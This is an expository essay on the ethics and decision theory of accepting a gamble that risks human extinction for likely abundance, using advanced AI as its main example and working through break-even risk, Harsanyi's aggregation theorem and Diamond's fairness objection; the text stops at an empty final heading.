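# Whether a large chance of abundance can justify a small chance of human extinction

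## The gamble and the terms needed to judge it

Some choices would probably make everyone much better off but might kill everyone. Ethics, decision theory (the study of rational choice under uncertainty) and welfare economics (which ranks social situations by how well people fare in them) all bear on whether one group may take such a gamble for people it has not asked, and how large the chance of disaster may be. The current debate is about advanced artificial intelligence, but the problem has the same structure for any technology.

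In its simplest form, the choice is between accepting the gamble and declining it. Accepting it gives everyone abundance with probability 1 − p and kills everyone immediately with probability p. Declining it leaves everyone with the status quo, which is the life they could expect anyway, including ordinary ageing, illness, eventual death and any other dangers in the world. To compare the options, we can assign a number to how good each outcome is for a person, with immediate death at 0, the status quo at 1 and abundance at a, where a is larger than 1.

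| Person | Gamble, if it would succeed (probability 1 − p) | Gamble, if it would fail (probability p) | Status quo, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | a | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone else | a | 0 | 1 |

"It would succeed" and "it would fail" are the two states of the world, meaning the ways the uncertainty could turn out. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) also sets out risky social choices person by person and state by state. Most concepts in the debate are ways of reading such a table.

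### What the numbers mean

The numbers in the cells are utilities. A utility measures how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, and the usual way to find it is to offer the person lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose she finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4, because that is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0).

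The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. If we put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, but the traveller's preferences stay the same. Setting death at 0 and the status quo at 1 is the same sort of convention, so for a single person, a is the only number in the table that carries information about their preferences. Lotteries also don't let us compare benefits between people. If Ann and Bob both have an a of 10, they would run the same risks for abundance, but abundance would not necessarily do them the same amount of good. Adding up their gains, or giving priority to the worse off, requires a further assumption to make their scales comparable.

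### Reading by person and reading by state

Judging a choice ex ante means reading along the table's rows to assess each person's prospects before anyone knows which state is the true one. Judging it ex post means looking down each column to see how well-being would be distributed if that state were the true one.

*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel, 2024) gives an example in which the two readings differ. Two patients have the same moderate illness. One medicine will completely cure one of them and do nothing for the other, with each equally likely to be cured. Another will certainly bring both halfway to recovery. If illness counts as 0 and full health as 10, each patient can expect 5 from either medicine, so the medicines are equal ex ante on average welfare. They differ ex post because the first always leaves one patient well and the other ill. In the extinction gamble, by contrast,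 everyone shares one fate, so nobody ends up worse off than anybody else, whatever the outcome.

Each reading has a corresponding principle. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that if everyone's prospects are better under one option, that option is better. It is appealing because it respects people's own judgement of their risks, but Cibinel applies it only where everyone affected shares the same evidence and probabilities, knows what is good for them, and has rational preferences. The first condition fails for AI, since people disagree widely about p.

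Statewise dominance is the principle that one option is better than another if its outcome is better in every possible state of the world. Fleurbaey defends it by imagining an adviser who shares the decision-maker's values and already knows the true state. If one option is better in every state, the decision-maker knows without asking that the adviser would recommend it, and it would be odd to go against that advice.

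Dominance does not settle whether to take the gamble, because the gamble turns out better than the status quo in one state (abundance) and worse in the other (death). The principle still matters because it rules out some otherwise attractive ways of judging risk. Ex ante Pareto does settle the question if the gamble improves everyone's prospects, and we have to compare a with p to find out whether it does.

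### The break-even risk

Take a person who maximises expected utility. The status quo is worth 1 to her. The gamble is worth

(1 − p) × a + p × 0 = (1 − p)a.

She does better with the gamble when (1 − p)a is greater than 1, which is to say when p is less than 1 − 1/a. The break-even risk, the highest extinction probability at which a criterion still accepts the gamble, is therefore

p* = 1 − 1/a.

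| Value of abundance (status quo = 1) | Break-even risk p* |
|---|---|
| a = 1.1 | about 9.1% |
| a = 2 | 50% |
| a = 10 | 90% |

A life only a tenth better than the present one would thus be worth a one-in-eleven chance of death. For small risks, the improvement needed is roughly equal to the risk, so a 1% chance of death requires a life about 1% better. These are high figures for a risk of killing everyone, but they follow from one line of algebra, so anyone who rejects them must reject one of its assumptions.

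It assumes, first, that there is a scale for a. One could find a by asking the person how probable success would have to be for her to be indifferent between the gamble and her present life. Health economists ask much the same question in a method called the standard gamble. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) asked 302 members of the British public to imagine ten years of living with seizures from a brain tumour. The alternative was a gamble between ten years in perfect health and a painless death within a week. On a scale from death at 0 to perfect health at 1, the mildest of the long-term conditions, with one seizure a year, was valued at 0.504. The worst, with at least one seizure a week that clouded awareness, was valued at 0.337. On average, respondents would have accepted a risk of death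 of up to about 50% to escape the first condition and about 66% to escape the second. If the scale is reset so that the present condition is 1, as it is here, a utility of 0.504 corresponds to an a of roughly 2.

So people say they would accept a large risk of their own death for a large improvement, but their answers vary widely. For one severe condition in the same survey, the mean was 0.318 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the answers spread, was 0.328. The improvement offered was a return from illness to ordinary health, so the answers are little help in estimating how much better abundance would be than ordinary health.

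If *a* comes from the risks a person says she would accept, the formula only returns her own answer. It can help her decide only if *a* comes from somewhere else, such as years of life, income, or a measure of welfare that does not depend on her attitude to risk. Cibinel assumes a welfare scale of that last kind and points out that a rational person may be risk-averse on it. She may agree that abundance would be twice as good as the life she has and still refuse to risk that life on a coin toss for it. The 50% in the table follows from "twice as good" only if people do, or should, maximise their expected welfare, a claim called Bernoulli's hypothesis.

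The value of a also differs between people. Suppose it is 10 for someone poor and gravely ill and 1.1 for someone young and comfortable, and p is 20%. The gamble is then worth 8 to the first person and 0.88 to the second. Ex ante Pareto gives no ranking in this case, so somebody has to weigh one person's gain against the other's loss.

The formula also needs a value for p, but under expected utility that value can be an average. Someone who thinks risks of 1% and 19% are equally likely can use 10%. But that average is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Fleurbaey's framework avoids this problem by giving the evaluator one fixed set of probabilities as her best estimate and leaving aside how she arrived at it.

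A third assumption is that the population is fixed. Fleurbaey also assumes this and adds that the population should include future generations where they matter. But extinction determines whether there will be any future generations. For someone who would be born only if humanity survives, one cell of the table would have to read "never exists", and it is disputed whether that cell can be given a number.

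Finally, death is assigned a value of zero. This is harmless as a choice of scale, but it can hide two substantive judgements. The first is that the present life is better than death. The questionnaire in *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* let respondents disagree by saying that they would take a treatment with no chance of success and certain death. For someone who would, no value of p is too high. The second judgement is that dying along with everyone else is no worse than dying alone. If the end of humanity is a further loss, extinction should have a negative value. With a at 2 and extinction at −8, the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 9, so the break-even risk falls from 50% to 10%.

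### Roulette, surgery and the opening bridge

Advanced AI is now the main case because it could benefit everyone or kill everyone. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that the industry hopes for enormous advances in medicine and productivity, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that unregulated development could end in human extinction. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics might also kill everyone, but they offer no comparable benefit.

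Russell compares the gamble to Russian roulette. *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, a report on a 2024 press event by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, quotes his complaint that private companies play it "with the entire human race for private gain". In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) go further and consider catastrophe very likely, because they believe that nobody can control a self-improving AI even in principle.

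The roulette comparison captures the sudden, irreversible loss and the fact that someone else holds the gun, but it leaves out the prize. A revolver with one round in six chambers kills with probability 1/6, and by the formula that risk would be acceptable to anyone for whom a exceeded 1.2. Roulette is mad because the survivors are no better off than before. Russell's phrase "for private gain" changes the payoffs in the table. If only the companies receive a and everyone else stays at 1 when things go well, the gamble makes everyone else's prospects worse at any p above zero. Whether that describes AI depends on who would share in the abundance, which the roulette comparison doesn't address.

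The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the comparison is misplaced. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) likens humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but offers many healthier years if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that people also die under the status quo, 170,000 of them every day, and that AI far more capable than humans might cure disease and ageing. These deaths are a reason to think that *a* is large. Under the assumptions of his simplest model, *a* is 35, which puts the break-even risk at about 97%.

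The surgery analogy includes the prize and the danger of doing nothing, which the roulette analogy leaves out, and it allows for waiting for a better surgeon. But a patient chooses for himself, and a failed operation kills only him, whereas failure here would kill everyone, including healthy people. Each person alive will die if untreated, but this is not obviously true of humanity, which has so far replaced its dead. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and the analogy fits them best.

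The mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close family members when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. As with AI, everyone shares the same fate, and most of them depend on someone else's actions. Häggström also lists three differences. In the taxi, the probability is known, the possible gain and loss are both tiny by comparison, and the driver asks permission, which the AI companies have not done. He holds that all three differences call for more restraint over AI than in the taxi.

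That seems right about permission and plausible about the unknown probability, but doubtful about the stakes. Expected utility weighs the size of the gain against the size of the loss, so gaining five minutes would justify risking 40 remaining years of life only if the chance of death were at most about one in four million. The driver's 1% is more than 40,000 times too high. If the gain is abundance instead of five minutes, it no longer follows that a 1% risk is too high. Häggström's argument is stronger for the decision he was considering, OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, because a single new model brings only part of whatever AI may eventually bring.

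Häggström finds one earlier case of people risking everything: the first test of an atomic bomb, Trinity, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the heat might set off fusion between nitrogen nuclei in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would sooner have accepted Nazi slavery than "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Calculations showed that such a fire would lose energy to radiation faster than it gained energy from fusion, and the test went ahead. Three of the physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, set out the argument in a report the following year. They judged a runaway reaction unreasonable to expect, but ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable".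 Later physics ruled the danger out entirely, but as Häggström stresses, the people in charge in 1945 did not know that. A small group had secretly estimated p for the whole of humanity and acted on its estimate, though the goal was a weapon for one side in a war rather than abundance for all.

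## Harsanyi's theorem: if everyone's prospects improve, society should accept

Ex ante Pareto gives no ranking when some people's prospects improve and others' get worse. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who handles risk coherently must settle such cases by adding up people's utilities. His conclusion is close to utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better if it has more total well-being. His two best-known arguments start from choices under risk, so they apply directly to a gamble with everyone's lives.

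### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, sketched the first argument in a few lines. Suppose a poor person recommends a distribution of income that favours the poor. As Mongin and Pivato observe in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, an onlooker cannot tell whether she is being fair or looking after herself. If she does not know whether she is rich or poor, self-interest can no longer explain her answer. Harsanyi's impartial observer is in that position, with an equal chance of being each member of society. In his later versions she also takes on that person's tastes, so to be Ann is to want what Ann wants. An observer who maximises expected utility will then prefer the option with the highest average,

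(1/n) × (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ),

where n is the number of people and U₁ is the first person's expected utility, U₂ the second's, and so on.

Under this veil of ignorance, an imagined observer chooses without knowing which member of society she will be. Usually this adds a risk, because she may turn out to be one of the losers. In the extinction gamble everyone lives or everyone dies, so her chance of death is p whoever she is. The veil hides only how much she would gain from abundance. If a is the same for everyone, she faces the same choice as each person already does, with the same break-even risk.

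A different decision rule behind the veil gives a very different answer. The political philosopher John Rawls, who made the veil famous, did not let the people behind it use probabilities. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that under his rule, maximin, the better social arrangement is the one whose worst-off members do better. Rawls meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, but someone who applied it to the gamble would refuse at any p above zero, since the worst outcome is immediate death. She would also have to refuse a one-in-a-billion risk, which is hard to accept when people run larger risks every day for small conveniences. The philosopher Lara Buchak has since proposed an observer who uses probabilities but gives extra weight to the worst cases.

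Even Harsanyi's observer needs an attitude to risk, and the argument doesn't specify whose it should be. Mongin and Pivato credit the economist Prasanta Pattanaik with noticing this in 1968. Two observers could know the same facts and be equally impartial, yet rank societies differently because one is more willing to take risks.

### The aggregation theorem

The second argument does not use an imaginary observer. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) shows from three premises that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi later called the philosophical content of these premises "almost trivial".

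1. Each person ranks prospects by expected utility.
2. Society, meaning whoever judges on everyone's behalf, also ranks prospects by expected utility, using some social utility function W.
3. Ex ante Pareto holds, in a slightly stronger form than before. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

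The second premise leaves open what W depends on, which might include equality or the glory of the state. The conclusion is that W can only be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

in which every weight can be positive. A constant may appear at the end, but it makes no difference to any comparison.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* why this follows for two people. Their proof also works on the scale used here. Let W(x, y) be the social utility of an outcome worth x to Ann and y to Bob, and let W(0, 0), where both are dead, be 0. We can now compare two ways of tossing a coin.

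| | Shared toss: heads | Shared toss: tails | Separate toss: heads | Separate toss: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | 0 | x | 0 |
| Bob | y | 0 | 0 | y |

Ann has an even chance of x or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of y or 0 in both. Each of them is indifferent between the tosses, so by the third premise society must be indifferent too. By the second premise, society values each toss at its expected social utility. Therefore

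½W(x, y) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y),

and since W(0, 0) is 0,

W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).

The social value of any outcome thus splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

It remains to show that Ann's part is proportional to her own utility. Bob's utility stays at 0 throughout. Abundance has a utility of a for Ann, which means she is indifferent between keeping the status quo for certain and taking a 1/a chance of abundance with death otherwise. Bob's prospects are the same either way, so society must also be indifferent, and W(1, 0) = (1/a) × W(a, 0). The same reasoning applies to every x between 0 and a, so Ann's part is w_A × x, where her weight w_A is W(1, 0). Bob's part is likewise w_B × y, and the total is w_A x + w_B y.

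The proof relies on outcomes that the extinction gamble never produces, in which one of the two flourishes while the other is dead. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this is harmless, because an ethical theory has to rank outcomes that are merely possible. Mathematicians and economists have proved the theorem without such outcomes, but the algebra is harder and the weights may not be unique.

### What the sum implies for the gamble

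If society accepts the gamble, each person's expected utility goes from 1 to (1 − p)a, where a can differ from person to person. Social utility therefore changes by the weighted sum of everyone's (1 − p)a − 1. If (1 − p)a − 1 is positive for every person, the sum is positive whatever the weights, so society should accept.

Ex ante Pareto alone implies that society should accept a gamble that improves everyone's prospects. Harsanyi's theorem shows what else a person must accept if she combines Pareto with expected utility, especially how she must decide when a gamble improves some people's prospects and worsens others'. Most of these commitments remain if Pareto is relaxed slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the principle nearly holds, the social ranking is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

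Ann is the poor, gravely ill person from the previous section, with an a of 10, and Bob is the young, comfortable one, with an a of 1.1. At a p of 20%, Ann gains 7 and Bob loses 0.12, so society should accept unless Bob's weight is more than 58 times Ann's. With equal weights, the break-even risk for the pair is about 82%, although Bob alone would accept no more than 9%.

But equal weights on this scale count Ann's present life and Bob's as equally good, which seems wrong given how they live. Suppose instead that abundance would be equally good for both. Ann's present life is then worth a tenth of abundance and Bob's ten elevenths, and equal weights on that scale put the break-even risk at about 50%. Both calculations are impartial in their way, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. Philosophers disagree about how to compare benefits to different people. John Broome holds that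 judgements about whose benefit counts for more help to determine how we measure benefits. Nebel, who quotes him, is inclined to think that we can compare people's well-being independently of such judgements. If Broome is right, we cannot measure Ann's gain and Bob's loss before judging whether the gain justifies the loss, because the measurement depends partly on that judgement.

Because W is a sum, it also makes no difference whether people die together or separately. One technology could kill each of eight billion people independently with a probability of 1%, which would almost certainly kill about 80 million people. Another could have a 1% chance of killing all eight billion and otherwise kill nobody. Each person faces the same 1% risk in both cases, so if nothing else differs, the two technologies have the same expected social utility. This is the coin-toss step of the proof with more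 people, so anyone who thinks one technology is worse has to reject a premise used in that step.

### What the utilities measure

The utilities in the sum come from choices between lotteries, so they already reflect each person's attitude to risk. Consider someone with 40 years left who can toss a coin for either 80 years or immediate death. If a is the ratio of years, it is 2, and she should be indifferent. Many people would refuse, which means their a is below 2, however good they expect the extra years to be. If the highest risk of death she would accept for the 80 years is 20%, her a is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. That number already includes her risk aversion, so marking the gamble down again for it would count it twice.

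How much this lowers the break-even risk depends on how quickly the utility of each extra year of life declines. The table compares a person whose utility is proportional to years of life with one whose utility grows only as the square root of those years.

| Years of life in abundance, as a multiple of the status quo | Break-even risk if utility is proportional to years | Break-even risk if utility is the square root of years |
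|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% |
| 35 | 97% | 83% |

If we read the 35 in Bostrom's simplest model as 35 times as many years, taking its square root lowers his break-even risk from 97% to 83%, which is still enormous. The square root is a mild form of caution, because a long enough life can still justify almost any risk. Someone who would not accept more than a 10% risk of death for any number of extra years has an a of at most 1.11, however long we estimate life in abundance to be.

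### The objection of Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi believed that the sum of these utilities was a sum of well-being, and that he had therefore given utilitarianism a new foundation. The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but rejected this interpretation. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), which reprints the main passages of the dispute, quotes his verdict that the result asserts "a good deal less than classical utilitarianism does". Bentham and his followers had a concept of well-being that did not depend on lotteries. Harsanyi's utilities only record which lotteries people prefer, and Sen saw no reason why they should match well-being in Bentham's sense.

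Mongin and Pivato give an example with money. A person prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. Her utility must therefore rise more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. This inequality only restates her choice. It doesn't show that the second $500 would do her more good than the first, because she may just like to gamble. If we cube the expected utility of every lottery, we get numbers that rank her lotteries in the same order, with different gaps between them.

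The economist John Weymark pointed out that if we replace everyone's utilities with such transformed numbers, society's ranking of prospects stays the same, but W is no longer their sum. In his view, the additive form reflects our choice of numbers, so it has no ethical significance.

Suppose that well-being does have a scale of its own, and that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units each with one in which one has 10 and the other none. Total well-being is the same, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours the equal outcome. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that a society that adds up the utilities of people who are cautious about their own well-being will also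 be averse to inequality between them. The theorem leads to utilitarianism only if people are, or should be, neutral about risks to their well-being, which is Bernoulli's hypothesis.

Fleurbaey and Mongin use Sen's own terms to answer his charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. They imagine an observer who already ranks outcomes that are certain by the sum of well-being, measured without reference to risk, and assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's premises. She now has two sums, one of well-being and one of lottery utilities, that must rank these outcomes in the same order. Under some technical conditions, this is possible only if each person's utility rises linearly with their well-being. If utilities were square roots of well-being, for example, the second sum would rank 5 and 5 above 10 and 0, while the first would rank them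 equally. The proof gives little help to anyone undecided about utilitarianism, because a prioritarian who began with a sum of square roots could use the same reasoning to show that utilities must be square roots of well-being.

Broome doubts that we have a clear idea, independently of lotteries, of how much better one life is than another. He suggests using Bernoulli's hypothesis to define these amounts. On this definition, if an even chance of abundance or death is exactly as good for someone as her present life, then abundance is better than her present life by as much as her present life is better than death.

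Greaves develops this reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. People moving cubic packages through doorways of various widths might ask whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. They can't answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. Greaves thinks "well-being" was probably just as indeterminate before economists had a theory of utility under risk. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose a meaning consistent with ordinary usage, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She also thinks his choice is better than its rivals, which include counting noticeable steps in pleasure or measuring the rate at which certain neurons fire. A scale based on judgements about which prospects are better is bound to have some connection with how much a change matters, while a count of neural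 events may have none. She concedes that the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism, since we can't compare one person's well-being with another's using lotteries alone.

This is a good defence of Harsanyi, but it creates a problem for advocates of the gamble who use it. If amounts of well-being get their meaning from lotteries, the break-even formula can only restate which risks a person would accept. Measuring well-being in years of life would not help, because that is one of the rival scales. Health economists use it in the time trade-off method, which, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, does not allow for diminishing returns to a longer life. An argument that multiplies years to get a large a therefore needs Bernoulli's hypothesis as a substantive claim about rational risk-taking, and Greaves's reply does not supply such a claim.

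Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an argument for the substantive claim. If the value of an outcome doesn't depend on who has which level of well-being, Harsanyi's premises imply that everyone's utility depends on well-being in the same way. Everyone would then have the same correct attitude to risk, and neutrality looks like the natural candidate because it is symmetrical. They admit that this shared attitude is hard to believe. Even someone who believed it could reply that the correct attitude might just as well be cautious.

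### The case for the gamble without total well-being

Even if Sen and Weymark are right, the case for accepting the gamble when everyone's prospects improve still holds, because it depends only on how each person ranks the two options. The numbers used to represent those rankings make no difference. Mongin and Pivato note that when people disagree, society can still weigh the interests of those affected without considering how well off everyone else is.

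A higher sum does not always mean that society does more good by accepting the gamble. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally well off now and abundance would double the well-being of both. Ann is neutral about risk, so her a is 2, while Bob is cautious and has an a of 1.25. At a p of 30%, the gamble is worth 1.4 to Ann and 0.875 to Bob, compared with 1 if they decline. With equal weights, her gain of 0.4 outweighs his loss of 0.125. But both would get the same benefit and run the same risk, so the sum goes up only because Ann is bolder, and it is not clear why her boldness should count as a reason to endanger Bob. The case for the gamble is therefore strongest when nobody's prospects get worse, which requires p to be below the break-even risk of the most cautious or most comfortable person affected.

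### Premises that the gamble strains

Even that case assumes that everyone agrees on p. Harsanyi's theorem uses lotteries whose probabilities are given, as in roulette. Mongin and Pivato contrast these with horse races, where bettors form their own probabilities. Whether advanced AI will kill everyone is much more like the question of which horse will win. When people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, Harsanyi's premises generally contradict one another.

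The theorem also assumes a fixed list of people, as Greaves makes explicit, but extinction would change that list. The formulas above would still hold if we restricted the list to people alive today, though that restriction is itself a moral position that the theorem does not justify.

Finally, the theorem requires society to rank prospects by expected utility. An individual may have good reason to do this with her own life, but the same rule may not suit judgements about how to treat many people. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi but consider the doubts about this premise serious. The proof uses the premise to conclude that society values a coin toss at the average of its two results. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society would then have no reason to toss a coin for something only one of two people can have, rather than simply give it to either of them.

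## Diamond's objection: fair chances

Ann and Bob have equal claims to a prize that they can't share, worth 4 to whoever gets it. Someone has to decide whether to give it to Ann or toss a coin for it.

| | Give it to Ann: heads | Give it to Ann: tails | Toss for it: heads | Toss for it: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In a two-page comment, Diamond objected to Harsanyi with a case like the following, which uses Fleurbaey's figures. A prize can either go to Ann or be decided by a coin toss between Ann and Bob. If it goes to Ann, her expected utility is 4 and Bob's is 0. If they toss for it, each has an expected utility of 2. The sum is 4 either way, so anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and weighs the two people equally must be indifferent. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

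Many people share his preference. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe two patients who need the same donated kidney equally and have waited equally long, and observe that drawing lots is a common answer. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, both to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and to guard against partiality. Only the first reason is Diamond's, and the second would not apply if we could be sure the crew were unbiased.

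Diamond rejected the sure-thing principle, which is part of the premise that society ranks prospects by expected utility. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some state, that state should make no difference to which option is better. In the table, Ann gets the prize on heads under both options, so heads should drop out of the comparison. On tails, Ann gets it under one option and Bob under the other, and by assumption it doesn't matter which of them gets it. The options should therefore be equally good. Diamond thought the result on heads does matter, because if Ann would have won on heads, it is only fair that Bob should win on tails.

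Harsanyi replied that a lottery doesn't make the final allocation more equal, since one person still ends up with everything and the other with nothing. He also held that people who judge on society's behalf should meet ordinary standards of rationality. As Mongin and Pivato report, Sen answered that this begs the question, because cases like Diamond's are a test of what those standards should be.

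### Equality of prospects

Ex ante egalitarianism generalises Diamond's judgement by applying inequality aversion to people's expected utilities. One calculates each person's expected utility, then combines the results in a way that favours an even spread, such as adding their square roots. Giving the prize to Ann scores √4 + √0 = 2, while the toss scores √2 + √2, or about 2.8. The rule respects ex ante Pareto, since the total rises whenever everyone's expected utility rises.

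Epstein and Segal derive a version of this view from axioms. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals and the Pareto principle, but replace society's sure-thing principle with two other conditions. The first concerns weighted coins. If two options are equally good, a lottery with a 1/3 chance of one and a 2/3 chance of the other is as good as a lottery with the chances reversed. The second is a preference for randomising: if two options are equally good overall, but some people prefer one and some the other, a fair toss between them is better than either. Together with a technical condition, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, meaning that it can contain their squares and products. For two people whom society treats alike, a simple case is

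W = k(U_A² + U_B²) + 2U_A U_B,

where k is at least 0 and less than 1. With k at ½, giving the prize to Ann scores 8, a fair toss scores 12 and a toss with a 3/4 chance for Ann scores 11. If k were 1, W would be the square of the sum and would rank options exactly as Harsanyi's sum does. Lower values of k express a stronger dislike of unequal prospects. This formula requires richer comparisons between people than Harsanyi's sum, because it has to make sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another.

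### Must we toss again?

Suppose the coin lands heads, so Ann is about to receive the prize and Bob no longer has a chance of it. If a minute ago it was better to toss the coin than to give Ann the prize, it seems better to toss again now. The same will be true after the next toss, and so on, so nobody ever gets the prize.

Epstein and Segal reply that Bob has had his chance, so he and Ann no longer have equal claims. They use an example to show the danger of forgetting this. Two people are to share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second 1, and society ranks options by the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each can expect 7. But if society applied the same formula afresh after the toss, it would give both units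 of money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. People who foresaw this would each expect only 6.5. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues more generally that giving priority to people with poor expectations can lead to a sequence of choices that lowers everyone's expectations. Epstein and Segal avoid the loss in their example by updating the weights after the toss. The loser then counts for less, because he had a good chance of winning, and society sticks to its plan.

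We usually think it irrational to let the past affect a decision when it no longer affects the results. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues that this principle is unappealing for collective decisions, where the past has a proper role. That seems right, since someone who lost a fair draw doesn't have the same complaint as someone who was left out of it.

If fair chances matter, there is a question of how far back to look for them. Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Epstein and Segal consider two people who differ only in eye colour, one of whom must go to war. Drafting whoever has green eyes looks arbitrary, but before birth each of them had a chance of having green eyes. Epstein and Segal concede that their theory favours randomising but does not settle whether nature has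 already done it, because it does not fix a starting date.

### Approving what will certainly be worse

Fleurbaey has a more serious objection. He imagines a climate change that will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones and harm the other, though nobody knows which. Suppose each region has a well-being of 5 without the change, while with it one will have 11 and the other 0, with equal chances. Each region's expected well-being rises to 5.5, so an ex ante egalitarian approves of the change. But if she scores outcomes by adding the square roots of the two regions' well-being, the present situation scores about 4.5 and either possible result only about 3.3. She knows that she will consider the result worse whichever region benefits, so her approval violates statewise dominance. In Fleurbaey's own version, each region's expected well-being stays the same, so she judges the change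 harmless although she is certain to regret it.

If a fair chance is worth anything at all, it should be worth accepting a slightly smaller prize. So we shouldn't treat fair chances as a mere tie-breaker in order to keep Diamond's verdict on the prize and reject this one. Suppose the toss is for a prize of 3.9, while Ann could have 4 outright. On heads, Ann gets 3.9 instead of 4. On tails, Bob gets 3.9, which is also worse than Ann's having 4 if it doesn't matter who has the prize. The toss leads to a worse outcome either way, so Diamond's own case has the same problem as the climate case, unless the table leaves something out.

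### Unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome thinks it does leave something out. If Bob gets no chance at the prize, he suffers an unfairness that losing a fair toss would not have caused, and we can include this harm in his utility. Suppose it is worth −1. Giving Ann the prize without a toss then yields a total of 3 in both states, while tossing for it yields 4, or 3.9 with the smaller prize. The toss is better in every state and has the higher sum, so we can agree with Diamond without giving up any of Harsanyi's premises. There is also no reason to toss again, since the first toss has already removed the unfairness.

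This seems the best way to understand Diamond's example, but it raises two problems. If we may add any consideration we like to the outcomes, Harsanyi's premises no longer rule much out, so we need an independent account of what is unfair and how bad it is. Expected utility theory also normally lets us consider any outcome as a certainty, and it is hard to make sense of Ann's being certain to get the prize by winning a fair toss. Bradley and Stefánsson see a "core of truth" in Broome's proposal but doubt that it settles how to describe the outcomes without contradiction. They prefer to treat chances as goods in themselves. A 50% chance of a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If each person's 50% chance of the prize were worth 2.2, the toss would have a total value of 4.4, and even someone who only added up people's prospects would prefer it.

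### When everyone faces the same gamble

In the basic extinction gamble, everyone has the same prospects, so there is no inequality for Diamond to object to. Epstein and Segal's formula gives the same break-even risk as Harsanyi's sum.

Counting unfairness as a harm makes no difference here. For Broome, fairness concerns how people who have claims to a good do relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is perfectly achieved if all of them get the same amount, "or indeed none at all". Everyone's death would be a catastrophe, but on this view it would not be unfair between the victims. Diamond's objection also doesn't support the view that a 1% chance of killing everyone together is worse than a separate 1% risk for each person, because an ex ante egalitarian is as indifferent between the two as Harsanyi is.

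### The old and the young

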